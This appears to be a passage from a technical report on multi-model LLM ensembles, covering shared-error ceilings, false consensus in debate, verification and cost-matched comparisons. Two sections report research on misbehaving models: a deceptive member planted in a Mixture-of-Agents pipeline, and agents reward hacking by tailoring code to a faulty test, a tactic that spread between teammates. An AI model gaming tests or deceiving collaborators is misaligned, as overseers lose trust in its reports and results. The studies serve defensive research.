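In both pools, every model is wrong on two questions and every pair is wrong together on one. Independent errors would produce the same counts, so every correlation is 0 and the effective number of models is 3. But β is 0 in the first pool and 25% in the second. The first pool has the higher ceiling, but its majority is right on only one question, against three in the second pool, so a low β does not guarantee a good vote either.

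Estimates of β from pairwise correlations were also too low for real models. Turkmen and colleagues, who select models using mutual information, represent shared errors with a Gaussian copula. In the simplest version, each model has a hidden score on each question, partly common to all models and partly its own, and it errs when that score falls below a cut-off. Chen fitted a copula of this kind to the MATH-500 results, and it predicted a β of 0.021. Allowing a separate correlation for every pair of models raised the prediction to 0.023, still less than half the observed 0.052. The simpler version matched the data for groups of two models, but its predictions became less accurate as the groups grew.

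A likely reason is that a few questions defeat almost every model. Suppose 5% of questions defeat every model, and on the rest each model independently errs 20% of the time. With m models:

β = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ᵐ

Three models give a β of 5.8% and ten give 5.0%. Adding more models can't reduce β below 5%, because the new models fail on the same questions as the old ones.

### The same questions without options

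Chen tested whether the answer format affects β with GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. In the multiple-choice version, each of the 130 questions was answered correctly by at least one of the 52 models. Chen then removed the options and had 18 models write their own answers. A panel of five models graded these against the reference answers by majority vote, and no model graded its own answer. On the 79 questions with answers from all 18 models, β was 0.127.

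Multiple-choice options may help a model recognise an answer it could not produce, or let it guess correctly. If 18 models guessed independently among four options, they would all be wrong only about 0.6% of the time. A large pool can therefore have a very high oracle accuracy (the share of questions on which at least one model is right) through guessing alone, and a selector cannot identify the lucky guesses. Some of the 98.4% oracle accuracy in the Colombian-law test may come from such guesses.

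The two versions of the test also differed in the number of models, and a pool of 52 has more chances to include a right answer than a pool of 18. But average accuracy among the 11 models that took both versions fell from 66% to 51%, so the format did make the questions harder.

The size of the effect depends on the grading. When an answer needed every judge's approval, β was 0.241, compared with 0.038 when one judge's approval was enough. Chen notes that the questions without complete answers tended to be harder, so the true figure may be higher than 0.127.

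These estimates are based on a small number of questions that every model got wrong. The next table gives the counts, with 95% intervals. The programming test used competition problems and ran each program against a set of test cases.

| Test | Models | Questions that all models got wrong | β | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (Chen) | 67 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% | 3.0% to 8.1% |
| Competitive programming (Chen) | 18 | 5 of 63 | 7.9% | 2.6% to 17.6% |
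| GPQA, multiple choice (Chen) | 52 | 0 of 130 | 0% | 0% to 3% |
| GPQA, written answers (Chen) | 18 | 10 of 79 | 12.7% | 6.2% to 22.0% |
| Colombian law, multiple choice | 15 | 5 of 305 | 1.6% | 0.5% to 3.8% |
| Relations between sentences (Kohli) | 9 | 51 of 1,000 | 5.1% | 3.8% to 6.7% |

The intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the limited number of questions, not errors in the answer key or the grading. The rows are hard to compare directly because their pool sizes differ.

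### A test to run before building

A builder can calculate the ceiling before writing any aggregation code. The labelled questions and stored answers used to choose the proposers are enough, with one graded answer from every candidate to each question:

1. Check that the questions are in the format that users will see. If users will write open questions, a multiple-choice test will probably make β look too low.
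2. Prefer questions whose answers became public after the models' training data ends. In Douven's tests, the commercial models' combined forecasts beat those of small local models by 35.8% on the full set of questions, but by only 8.9% on questions that postdated all the models' training data.
3. Read the questions that every model got wrong. Correct faulty labels and remove questions that no model could answer from the prompt, then grade again.
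4. Find the best model's accuracy, a, and the share of questions that all the models got wrong, β. Do this for the group that the pipeline would actually use as well as for the full list of candidates.
5. Calculate the largest possible gain, 1 − β − a, and compare it with the smallest gain that would justify the extra cost.

Suppose the best of five models is right on 352 of 400 questions, and all five are wrong on 20. Then a is 88%, β is 5%, and the largest possible gain from selection is 7 percentage points, because the best model is wrong and at least one other is right on 28 questions. The 95% interval for this largest possible gain is 4.7 to 10.0 points. If the extra calls would be worth paying for only with a gain of 12 points, the builder can rule out selection at this stage. If three points would be enough, selection could still be worthwhile, but this calculation doesn't show that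 any real method would gain that much.

The builder can answer part of that question by using the stored answers to count how many of the 28 questions a vote gets right and how many of the best model's 352 right answers it overturns. If the vote gets 12 of the 28 right but overturns 15 right answers, it does worse than the best model alone, despite the seven-point ceiling on gains.

Synthesis needs a separate trial, because the builder can't tell from the stored answers what new answer the aggregator would write. The builder can run the aggregator on all 400 questions and score the 20 that every model got wrong separately. With only 20 questions, the estimated recovery rate will be very uncertain. Even if the aggregator got half of them right, overall accuracy would rise by only 2.5 points, and errors on the other 380 questions could cancel the gain.

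## False consensus, corrupted models and checks against evidence

Models trained on similar data can make the same errors without communicating. In a layered ensemble, errors can also spread from one model to another, because each layer after the first reads the previous layer's output. In the pen example, the proposers answer 408, 408 and 398, and 408 is right. Their disagreement shows a builder that at least one answer is wrong. But if the second-layer models accept the working behind 398, all three may write 398. The aggregator then receives three matching answers and no sign of the earlier disagreement. This is a false consensus, in which models agree because they copied one another.

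### How a wrong answer spreads

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) examined debates among five models on MMLU-Pro. It isolated 487 cases in which a model kept its answer after reconsidering alone and after seeing only the others' answers, but switched after reading their full reasoning. These switches turned a right answer wrong slightly more often (166 cases) than they corrected an error (146 cases). In the other 175 cases, the model replaced one wrong answer with another.

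A second experiment gave GPT-4o the same wrong answer with different kinds of support. GPT-4o adopted the answer 64.4% of the time when it came without reasoning, 78.2% when it came with invalid or irrelevant reasoning, and 87.0% when the reasoning was wrong but specific to the question. The experiment used questions on which models had already proved easy to mislead, so ordinary rates should be lower. The differences still suggest that a detailed explanation makes a wrong answer more persuasive.

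The number of models on each side also matters. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), models that started in a correct majority ended with the right answer more than 97% of the time. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that models were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other model shared it. Yet a layered ensemble could improve most on a vote when only one model is right.

A model that adopts its peers' wrong answer may still retain the information behind its first answer. *Silent Dissent* (2026) had scripted peers all give the same wrong answer, then examined the internal activity of the models that adopted it. In three of the four models tested, that activity still represented the fact that supported the original answer. Agreement in the last layer can therefore overstate how much the models' internal representations have changed, so the first-layer answers are worth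 keeping for comparison.

### Whether discussion improves answers on average

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) argued that discussion alone does not change a model's expected chance of being right. In their theory, a model holds a weight for each possible answer, and its chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, the model adds 1 to an answer's weight for every model that gave that answer.

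Let p be a model's chance of giving the right answer, A its total weight and n the number of answers it reads, including its own. If the models that wrote those answers also have an average chance p of being right, then np of the answers are right on average. Hence:

expected new chance = (Ap + np)/(A + n) = p

Suppose each of five identical models gives the right answer a weight of 6 and a wrong one a weight of 4, so p is 0.6. If four of the first answers are right, p rises to 10/15, or 0.67, but it falls to 7/15, or 0.47, if only one is right. The average of p over all possible first rounds stays at 0.6, which makes p what mathematicians call a martingale.

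The theorem covers each model's own accuracy, but a vote can be less accurate after the discussion than before it. In this example, a vote among the first answers is right 68.3% of the time. A vote after one round of discussion is right 67.5% of the time, because all five models have read the same answers and are more likely to be wrong together.

The proof assumes that models count the answers they read and ignore the quality of the reasoning. It also assumes that a model's chance of being right equals the average among the models it reads, which is true when identical models all read one another. Choi and colleagues extend the result to unequal models by tracking a measure for the whole group.

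They tested five copies of a small model on seven benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B, voting averaged 76.9%, the best form of debate 73.8% and a single answer 72.1%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the averages were 72.4%, 69.9% and 62.0%. The whole Qwen gap between voting and debate comes from simple arithmetic problems, where voting scored 99% and two-round debate 76%. The two methods were level on the other six benchmarks. The models' average individual accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts.

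Most replies to the theorem accept its mathematics but dispute its assumption that models only count one another's answers. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) compare the theorem with an earlier proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat voting. That proof requires at least one first-round answer that fits the truth better than any alternative. Yoa and colleagues conclude that discussion neither helps nor hurts when similar models exchange answers freely, but helps when one of them supplies an answer the others can recognise as right. They propose consulting other models only when a leading model seems unsure. However, their proof that this raises accuracy assumes that the leading model does better after reading a right answer, which is the point in dispute.

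Two other replies change what the models do. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that accuracy should drift upward if models weight answers by confidence scores that track correctness. It also notes that more varied first answers raise the starting odds of success without changing the drift. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) argues that training can produce a similar drift by making models better at criticising what they read.

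Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, split the gain over voting into three parts:

gain = (right answer present but outvoted × share recovered) + (right answer absent × share newly solved) − (vote already right × share damaged)

Suppose a vote is right on 70% of questions, the right answer is present but outvoted on 15%, and absent on the other 15%. If discussion recovers 40% of the outvoted answers, solves 5% of the questions where the right answer was absent, and makes 5% of the right votes wrong, accuracy rises by 6 + 0.75 − 3.5 = 3.25 percentage points. If it recovers only 20% of the outvoted answers, the gain shrinks to 0.25 points.

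In their tests, Qwen2.5-3B gained little from discussion, as the theorem predicts, while the newer Qwen3-4B consistently did better after discussion than in its own first-round vote. With the same computing budget, debate with Qwen3-4B averaged 74.8% over eight sets of questions, against 71.6% for a vote among 20 samples. Most of that gain came from a set of 60 questions on morality, where the vote scored 30% and debate 50%. Over the other seven sets, debate was only 0.8 points ahead. Models can therefore do more than count votes, and Farmanfarmaian's aggregator also did so when it found the only right answer among four. But the benefit in ordinary use may be small.

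### Escaping a wrong consensus

If most reports are already wrong, reconciling them again can make even more of them wrong. *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus* (Gupta, 2026) studies a shared record with 16 slots, each holding one report of the same yes-or-no fact. At the start, 14 reports are wrong. An ordinary update draws three reports at random and writes their majority answer into a random slot. A check looks up the true value and writes it into a random slot.

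If a share x of the reports is wrong, the chance that an ordinary update writes a wrong answer is:

g(x) = 3x² − 2x³

With 14 of 16 wrong, x is 87.5% and g(x) is 95.7%, so the new report is more likely to be wrong than the one it replaces. When x is below one half, ordinary updates tend to remove errors.

Nine checks reduce the expected number of wrong reports from 14 to 7.8, just under half of the 16 slots. But the group then recovers only about 52% of the time, because some checks go to slots that are already right and the group can return to the wrong answer by chance. Reaching a 95% chance of recovery takes 23 checks. Many of these are needed only because slots are chosen at random. If each check goes to a different slot, 16 checks correct everything, and a system that can copy the result of one lookup into every slot needs only one lookup.

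Gupta also compared the timing of 12 checks in a run of 128 updates, first by calculation and then with two OpenAI models as the readers. The table shows the average share of reports still wrong at the end.

| Reader | Checks at the start | Checks spread out | Checks at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact majority rule | 29.8% | 69.2% | 45.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33.7% | 59.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 51.4% | 42.4% | 30.6% |

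Early checks did best under the exact rule because they gave later updates a better majority to copy. GPT-4.1 mini behaved much like that rule. When two of its three reports were wrong, it wrote the wrong answer in 95 of 96 cases, compared with 60 of 96 for nano. Each model had only 18 runs per schedule, and neither early nor late checks differed significantly from spread-out ones. Late checks also had a measurement advantage because few or no updates followed them. With mini, early checks left every report right in 11 runs and every report wrong in six, while late checks never left every report right.

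The experiment therefore doesn't settle when to check, but it does show a limit of reconciliation. Gupta chose the true values at random and gave the readers only the reports, so they couldn't work out the values independently. A model in a layered ensemble can often solve the question again, but for a fact it can't work out, such as the current status of an order, it depends on the source as those readers did.

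### One deceptive member

A deceptive model can do more harm to an ensemble than one that makes ordinary mistakes. *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) tests this in a Mixture-of-Agents pipeline with two layers of three models and a final aggregator. The main task was answering multiple-choice questions about long passages. The aggregator had no access to the passage, and the honest models already had the right answers, so the scores measure how well the pipeline passes those answers on.

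The table shows the effect of making one second-layer model deceptive, using the more harmful of the two kinds of deception tested on the passages. The last row gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval.

| Task and aggregator | All members honest | One deceptive member |
|---|---|---|
| Passage split among the models, Mixtral-8x22B | 92.8% | 44.3% |
| Full passage, Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 71.8% |
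| Full passage, Llama-3.1-70B | 97.4% | 87.8% |
| Full passage, Llama-3.1-405B | 99.0% | 91.8% |
| AlpacaEval, Llama-3.1-70B | 49.2% | 37.9% |

In the worst case, accuracy fell close to the 37.9% that Mixtral scored without the passage or any help. The loss was much smaller when every model except the aggregator had the whole passage, because honest members could then contradict the deceptive one. Larger aggregators reduced the damage on the passage questions but not on AlpacaEval, where one deceptive member cancelled the ensemble's entire gain over the 38.1% that Llama-3.1-70B scores alone.

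The harm also depended on which layer the deceptive models were in. With the full passage and Llama-3.1-70B as the aggregator, three deceptive models cut accuracy to 23.2% when they filled the first layer and to 64.2% when they filled the second. Those in the second layer did less harm because they had read honest answers. When Wolf and colleagues made them ignore those answers, deception became more harmful closer to the aggregator, so a builder can't treat either layer as safe.

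Removing the deceptive model's answer raised accuracy by 15 to 45 points, even though part of the passage went with it. A real system has to identify that answer first. Wolf and colleagues tried four defences that need no labelled data, in the worst case from the table:

- Sort the second-layer answers into two groups by meaning and discard the smaller group. Accuracy recovered to 82%.
- Run the aggregator on different subsets of the answers, sort the results in the same way and discard the smaller group. This reached 80%, but needs several extra calls.
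- Run the aggregator on the same subsets and take a majority vote. This reached 61%.
- Show the aggregator all the answers and the group each belongs to. This reached 55%.

The best defence recovered nearly four fifths of the lost accuracy. On AlpacaEval, the first two defences restored the full win rate. These tests had only one deceptive member, and discarding the smaller group works only if the majority is honest. The same filter could throw out a lone right answer, so a builder should measure its damage rate when every model is honest.

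A group can also be misled from outside. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026), acceptance of unsupported claims stayed above 50% after a majority vote or a final judge's review.

### Cheating that spreads through shared work

Models can pick up forbidden methods from one another as well as wrong answers. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents (models that can use tools) programming problems with one faulty test that every correct program failed. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests, so an honest agent had to submit code that failed or report the problem.

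Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, a shared record showed each agent its teammates' code and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1, and from 17% to 58% for the newer gpt-5.6-terra.

Catching the cheat gave limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat after its review still cheated. Labelling a cheat as accepted cannot be the whole cause, because even a rejected cheat shows other agents how to pass the test. Warnings from an honest agent worked much better if they came before the cheat was accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the record marked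 it as accepted.

Agents sometimes cheated without contact with other agents. When the team instructions stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Most of the experiments used only gpt-5.6-luna, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others, but none of 3,055 agents cheated on the next problem.

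These results matter to any pipeline that shows later models both the earlier answers and their scores. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. Removing rejected work from the shared record might also help, but the experiments did not test this.

### Checks that work differently from the proposers

Another model that reads the same answers can repeat their mistakes. Running a program or looking up a record provides evidence that the proposers did not write. This evidence can still be wrong, as the faulty tests were, so a builder needs to check the tests and sources too.

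Many answers can't be checked against a test or source. Checking such an answer step by step makes the checker examine it differently, though it adds no outside facts unless the checker looks them up. In *Theoria*, Saldivar and Slivinski (2026) describe a system that rewrites a solution as a series of small changes. Each change needs one justification, which can be a citation, a computation or a fact given in the problem. Separate model calls then judge whether each justification covers the whole change. If a solution divides by x without establishing that x is not zero, the check of that step should reveal the missing condition.

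The system certified answers to 105 of 185 expert-level problems, and 96 of those matched the answer key (91.4%). Two ordinary judges, Claude Opus and a GPT-based one, each scored whole answers. Of the 105 answers each rated highest, 97 and 98 were right, so the step-by-step method was no more accurate overall.

Theoria's value may lie in making different mistakes from other checkers. Saldivar and Slivinski measured the overlap between two checkers by dividing the number of wrong answers that both accepted by the number that at least one accepted. The overlap was 0.14 for Theoria and Opus (2 of 14) and 0.36 for Theoria and the GPT-based judge (4 of 11). The solver had given 30 wrong answers, so two checkers that each independently accepted about eight of them would share about two. Theoria and Opus shared two, while Theoria and the GPT-based judge shared four.

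These comparisons rest on only 15 problems, and all three checkers failed on two of them. When at least two checkers had to approve an answer, 102 of the 109 accepted answers were right (93.6%). When all three had to approve, 65 of 67 were right (97.0%), but far fewer answers were accepted. The small improvement from requiring two approvals could be due to chance.

A test with planted errors gives stronger evidence that the format matters. GPT-5.5 checked 95 flawed proofs in both formats. It caught 94.7% of the errors when checking step by step and 83.2% when judging the whole proof. Most of the difference came from hidden assumptions, where it caught 29 of 32 step by step and 20 of 32 when judging the whole proof. It caught 19 of 20 arithmetic mistakes either way. A builder can therefore get some variety from one model by changing how it checks.

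### False alarms

A strict checker also rejects correct answers. Theoria declined 80 problems. The solver had answered 58 of them correctly, which is 37% of all its correct answers.

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with prompts designed to find errors in competition proofs. Twelve such prompts together let GPT-OSS-120B find the errors in all but three of 140 flawed proofs, but individual prompts made it reject up to 37.3% of correct ones. A strict step-by-step prompt from an earlier benchmark also made models reject too many correct proofs. Naik and colleagues suggest that a model judging each step alone can miss the overall structure that justifies it.

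The harm from false alarms depends on how often the proposers are right. Suppose they answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a checker catches 95% of wrong answers but rejects 37.3% of right ones. It rejects 95 wrong answers and about 336 right ones, so only 22% of its alarms are justified. If a person reviews every alarm, most of that time is wasted. If every alarm triggers a rewrite, the pipeline puts about 336 right answers at risk to repair at most 95 wrong ones.

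Combining several checks can reduce both kinds of mistake. Naik and colleagues made 12 calls to one model, five with a general grading prompt and seven with specialised ones, and accepted a proof if at least eight calls approved it. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. For Qwen3.5-35B on one set of proofs, it rose from 75.5% to 85.2%. The share of proofs that received the same verdict in three repeated runs rose from 76.8% to 92.0%.

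Their threshold of eight came from tests on labelled proofs. A new task needs its own threshold, which the builder has to set in the same way, using a mix of right and wrong answers in roughly the proportion that the proposers produce.

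## Comparing the ensemble with a single model at equal cost

A pipeline that makes ten model calls should beat a single call, because extra computation tends to help however the pipeline uses it. In Choi and colleagues' tests, for example, debate beat a single answer on average but lost to a plain vote, which needed fewer calls.

A fair test therefore compares the pipeline with other uses of the same budget:

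- The best single model the builder could use, even if it is not part of the pipeline.
- That model with more reasoning.
- Self-consistency, with as many samples as the budget allows. For open-ended tasks, an aggregator can merge the samples instead, as in Self-MoA.

Letting a single model reason for longer can be a strong alternative to an ensemble and use far fewer tokens. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), one Qwen model received ten times the usual output limit and an instruction to work carefully and verify its answer. It scored 66.7% on a hard set of MMLU questions with 619 tokens, while debate scored 60.7% with 17,401. But the same instruction lowered a Ministral model's accuracy on hard arithmetic problems from 24.7% to 18.7%, so a builder has to test this option too.

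### Tokens, money and waiting time

Two systems can be equal in tokens used, in money spent or in how long the user waits for an answer. The token count includes everything the models read and write, including hidden reasoning and earlier answers that later models read again.

The choice of measure can change which system looks best. Suppose a pipeline has three rounds of three small models, followed by an aggregator. The question is 200 tokens long, each call in the pipeline writes 1,000 tokens, and each call after the first round also reads three earlier answers. The small models cost $0.50 per million tokens read and $2 per million written. A large model costs $2 and $10 respectively and writes 12,000 tokens to answer the same question. Every model writes 100 tokens per second, and calls in the same round run in parallel. Suppose that all three systems in the table are equally accurate.

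| System | Tokens | Money | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, ten calls to small models | 33,000 | 3.2 cents | 40 seconds |
| One call to the large model | 12,200 | 12.0 cents | 120 seconds |
| Self-consistency, 20 samples from a small model | 24,000 | 4.2 cents | 10 seconds |

The large model uses the fewest tokens, the pipeline costs the least money, and self-consistency is the fastest. The strength of the baseline also depends on which measure is held equal. A builder could draw 27 samples from a small model with the pipeline's 33,000 tokens, but only 15 with its 3.2 cents, because most of the pipeline's tokens are input tokens, which are cheaper than output tokens.

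Waiting time also depends on hardware. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), two samples from each of five models took 1.6 times as long as ten samples from one model when everything ran on one processor. With five processors, the ensemble took about a third of the time the single model took on one, but the single model would presumably have been about as fast as the ensemble if it had also had five. *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (2026) points out that a parallel ensemble must also wait for its slowest member.

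Matching the number of calls can hide a large difference in tokens. Suppose K models debate for T rounds, and each reads the others' answers from the previous round. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, shows that the debate uses as many tokens as this number of independent samples:

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

Here r is the share of one sample's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. With five models, three rounds and r = 0.5, the debate makes 15 calls but uses as many tokens as 35 samples.

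Systems rarely match on every measure of resource use, but comparing them can still be informative. Under Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule, an assessor can credit a pipeline with a gain only if it beats a baseline that used at least as much of the chosen resource. The assessor can rule out a gain if a baseline did at least as well as the pipeline while using no more of that resource.

### Results at matched budgets

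*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on tasks that require tools and many steps. It tested 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark, using models that included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On financial analysis, the success rate rose from 34.9% for a single agent to 63.1% for a team with a coordinator, a relative gain of 80.8%. On a planning task in Minecraft, the success rate fell from 56.8% for a single agent to 17.0% for a team whose agents worked independently, a relative loss of 70%. The average change across all the team results was −0.3%.

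The single agent and the teams had the same maximum number of steps, but the teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens. The teams' losses are convincing because they did worse despite using more tokens, but their gain on financial analysis does not establish an advantage when both use the same number of tokens. The independent design joined the agents' outputs without comparing them, so its losses are weak evidence about aggregators that evaluate proposals.

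Kim and colleagues estimate that teams tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Below that rate, a team can still do worse than a single agent. On command-line tasks, a single agent succeeded 34.4% of the time and a team with a coordinator 27.8%.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) instead gave every system the same limit on reasoning tokens. Its questions require linking several facts, and each team consists of copies of one model. The table shows average accuracy over two benchmarks and four models: Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the "roles" design, an aggregator combines the work of two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic. In the last column, a judge picks one of several independent answers.

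| Limit on reasoning tokens | Single model | Debate | Roles | Independent answers and judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% | 36.3% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% | 38.1% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 42.3% | 42.0% |

The single model scored below debate only at the smallest token limit, which left almost no room for reasoning. With 10,000 tokens, the designs scored nearly the same. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, some teams scored higher than the single model. On one benchmark, independent answers with a judge scored 71.9% against 69.2% for the single model at the 10,000-token limit, although the confidence intervals overlapped. On the other, debate scored 47.0% against 41.9% at 5,000 tokens, but prompting the single model for a longer analysis raised its score to 45.5%.

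In theory, a single model that sees everything has an advantage, because messages between models are derived from the original material and can't contain more information about the right answer than that material does. But real models do not use all their input well. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the input tokens with random ones, the advantage reversed, and a pipeline that worked through the question in steps did better than a single call.

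Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested Mixture-of-Agents using Llama-3.1-8B on 250 MMLU-Pro questions. A two-layer pipeline was 7.2 points less accurate (95% interval 2.8 to 11.8) than self-consistency with the same number of tokens. Debate scored 56.7% with 19,571 tokens, while a vote among 16 samples scored 58.1% with 13,982. Debate ended with a unanimous wrong answer on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples.

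Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also audited nine published studies, with similar results. Of 123 comparisons in which a multi-agent system beat a single answer, 53 showed no gain once the single model could take several samples. Six of the nine studies were designed as sceptical checks, and one supplied over a third of the configurations, so the audit is not a representative survey.

Other uses of an extra call can also be worse than another sample. In *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), small models that wrote eight solutions and picked the best themselves were 2.4 to 14.1 points less accurate than with self-consistency using the same number of tokens, though only three of the six differences were statistically significant. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports that a team of agents scored the same as a single agent (0.739), even with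 two to three times the computation.

Ensembles do win some comparisons. The audit includes a 2026 study by Wunderlich and colleagues in which multi-agent systems scored 2.0 points higher on average at comparable computation, but that average covers only two comparisons, read from published plots. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared five multi-agent designs on forecasting questions. An ensemble of independent forecasts cost about $0.10 per question and was more accurate than debate, at $0.23, or a coordinated team of specialists, at $0.31. A step-by-step pipeline was the most accurate and the most expensive.

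Communication could also help when each model holds different evidence. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's artificial test of this, debate was right 18.2% of the time, compared with 1.0% for a vote that used about the same number of tokens. But both scored below the 25% expected from random guessing, and a single call with all the evidence scored 92.5%.

Most of these tests used copies of one model, so they are better evidence against discussion than against mixing different models. The best evidence for mixing is still Chen's 2.7-point gain over repeated samples of the best model.

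### Waiting time in layered pipelines

In June 2026, *From Talking Words to Sharing Thoughts* reported that Mixture-of-Agents, run with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, made 19 calls, used about 56,000 tokens and took 240 to 246 seconds per question. Graph-of-Agents, a related layered design run with models of the same size, made 11 calls and took 88 to 100 seconds. The paper's own method made three parallel calls and took 0.15 to 0.20 seconds.

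The system's developers compared it with its rivals under conditions that favoured it. The method reads each model's probabilities for the multiple-choice options, so the models don't have to write out any reasoning, but it can't yet handle open-ended questions. The paper describes the baseline calls as sequential, though 19 calls would fit three rounds of six models followed by one aggregator call. If each round ran in parallel and all calls took equally long, the baseline would need only four steps and take about 52 seconds instead of 246.

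The extra time did not improve accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, Mixture-of-Agents scored 53.3%, below both its best member alone (53.9%) and self-consistency (54.1%). The new method scored 55.4%, but this gain needs independent confirmation. The audit in *PACE* shows why: another multi-agent method was 8.9 points ahead of its baselines in its developers' report, but 2.4 points behind in a later study.

### Multi-model products in 2026

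Microsoft and Perplexity both sell tools that combine models from different companies. Microsoft's report-writing tool, Researcher, gained two such features in March 2026. In Critique, one model drafts a report and another reviews and improves it. In Council, an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model each write a full report, and a judge model summarises where they agree and differ. Microsoft offers Council to Copilot subscribers in its early-access programme.

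The available accuracy figures come from Microsoft, the seller. Its blog post *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026) reports results on DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks. Critique scored 7.0 points higher than Perplexity Deep Research with Claude Opus 4.6, the best system in the original DRACO paper. It scored 2.58 points higher than Researcher's single-model version on factual accuracy and 3.33 points higher on breadth and depth.

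Those gains were statistically significant, but they do not show an advantage at equal cost. The post gives no token, price or waiting-time figures, and does not mention giving the single model a second pass to revise its own draft. GPT-5.2 graded the reports, so a preference for text from OpenAI models could have affected the scores. The post also gives no accuracy figures for Council and no count of the errors that either feature corrected or introduced.

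Perplexity's Model Council, launched for subscribers to its Max plan, is closer to a one-layer Mixture-of-Agents pipeline. According to AINews' *Perplexity launches Model Council to cross validate AI answers across top models*, it sends a question to three models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0, and another model merges their answers. No accuracy, cost or error-correction figures for it appear to be public.

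### A test with 500 questions

If the ceiling test leaves enough room for a worthwhile gain, a builder can compare the finished pipeline with its alternatives as follows:

1. Fix the models, prompts, layers, stopping rule and main cost measure before looking at the test questions. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's simulation of 20 designs with no real advantage, ignoring the search for the best one produced a false gain 24.6% of the time.
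2. Run the pipeline and every baseline on the same questions. Include a vote among the first-layer answers, which needs no extra calls.
3. Record whether each answer is right, along with its tokens, price and waiting time. Count failed and repeated calls.
4. Taking each baseline's answers as the starting point, count how many the pipeline repairs and how many it damages.
5. Test whether the difference between the two counts could be due to chance. Questions on which both systems are right or both are wrong do not affect this test.
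6. Divide the pipeline's extra cost by the net number of corrected errors:

cost per net corrected error = (pipeline cost − baseline cost)/(repaired − damaged)

Suppose the pipeline answers 430 of 500 questions correctly and costs $50 in total. The table compares it with three baselines. The last column gives the probability of a split between repairs and damage at least this uneven if the two were equally likely.

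| Baseline | Right answers | Total cost | Repaired | Damaged | Net corrected | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, one call | 410 | $5 | 45 | 25 | 20 | 0.02 |
| Same model, more reasoning | 424 | $20 | 34 | 28 | 6 | 0.53 |
| Self-consistency | 427 | $50 | 26 | 23 | 3 | 0.78 |

Compared with one call, the pipeline costs $45 more and corrects a net 20 errors, which works out to $2.25 per error. The gain is 4.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 0.7 to 7.3, so the cost per net corrected error could plausibly be anywhere from about $1.20 to $12.

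The pipeline looks much less attractive against the other baselines. More reasoning corrects a net 14 errors for an extra $15, or $1.07 each. The pipeline corrects a net six more for another $30, or $5 each, and those six could easily be due to chance. At equal cost, the pipeline leads self-consistency by 0.6 points, with an interval from −2.1 to 3.3, so the test does not show which is better. To choose between them, a builder would need a larger test or another reason, such as waiting time.

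A price per corrected error can't be calculated if the pipeline damages at least as many answers as it repairs. This happened with Tran and Kiela's step-by-step pipeline when it used Gemini 2.5 Flash with a limit of 1,000 reasoning tokens. Out of 1,175 questions, the pipeline was right on 72 that the single model got wrong and wrong on 124 that the single model got right, a net loss of 52 right answers. It also wrote about twice as many visible reasoning tokens as the single model.
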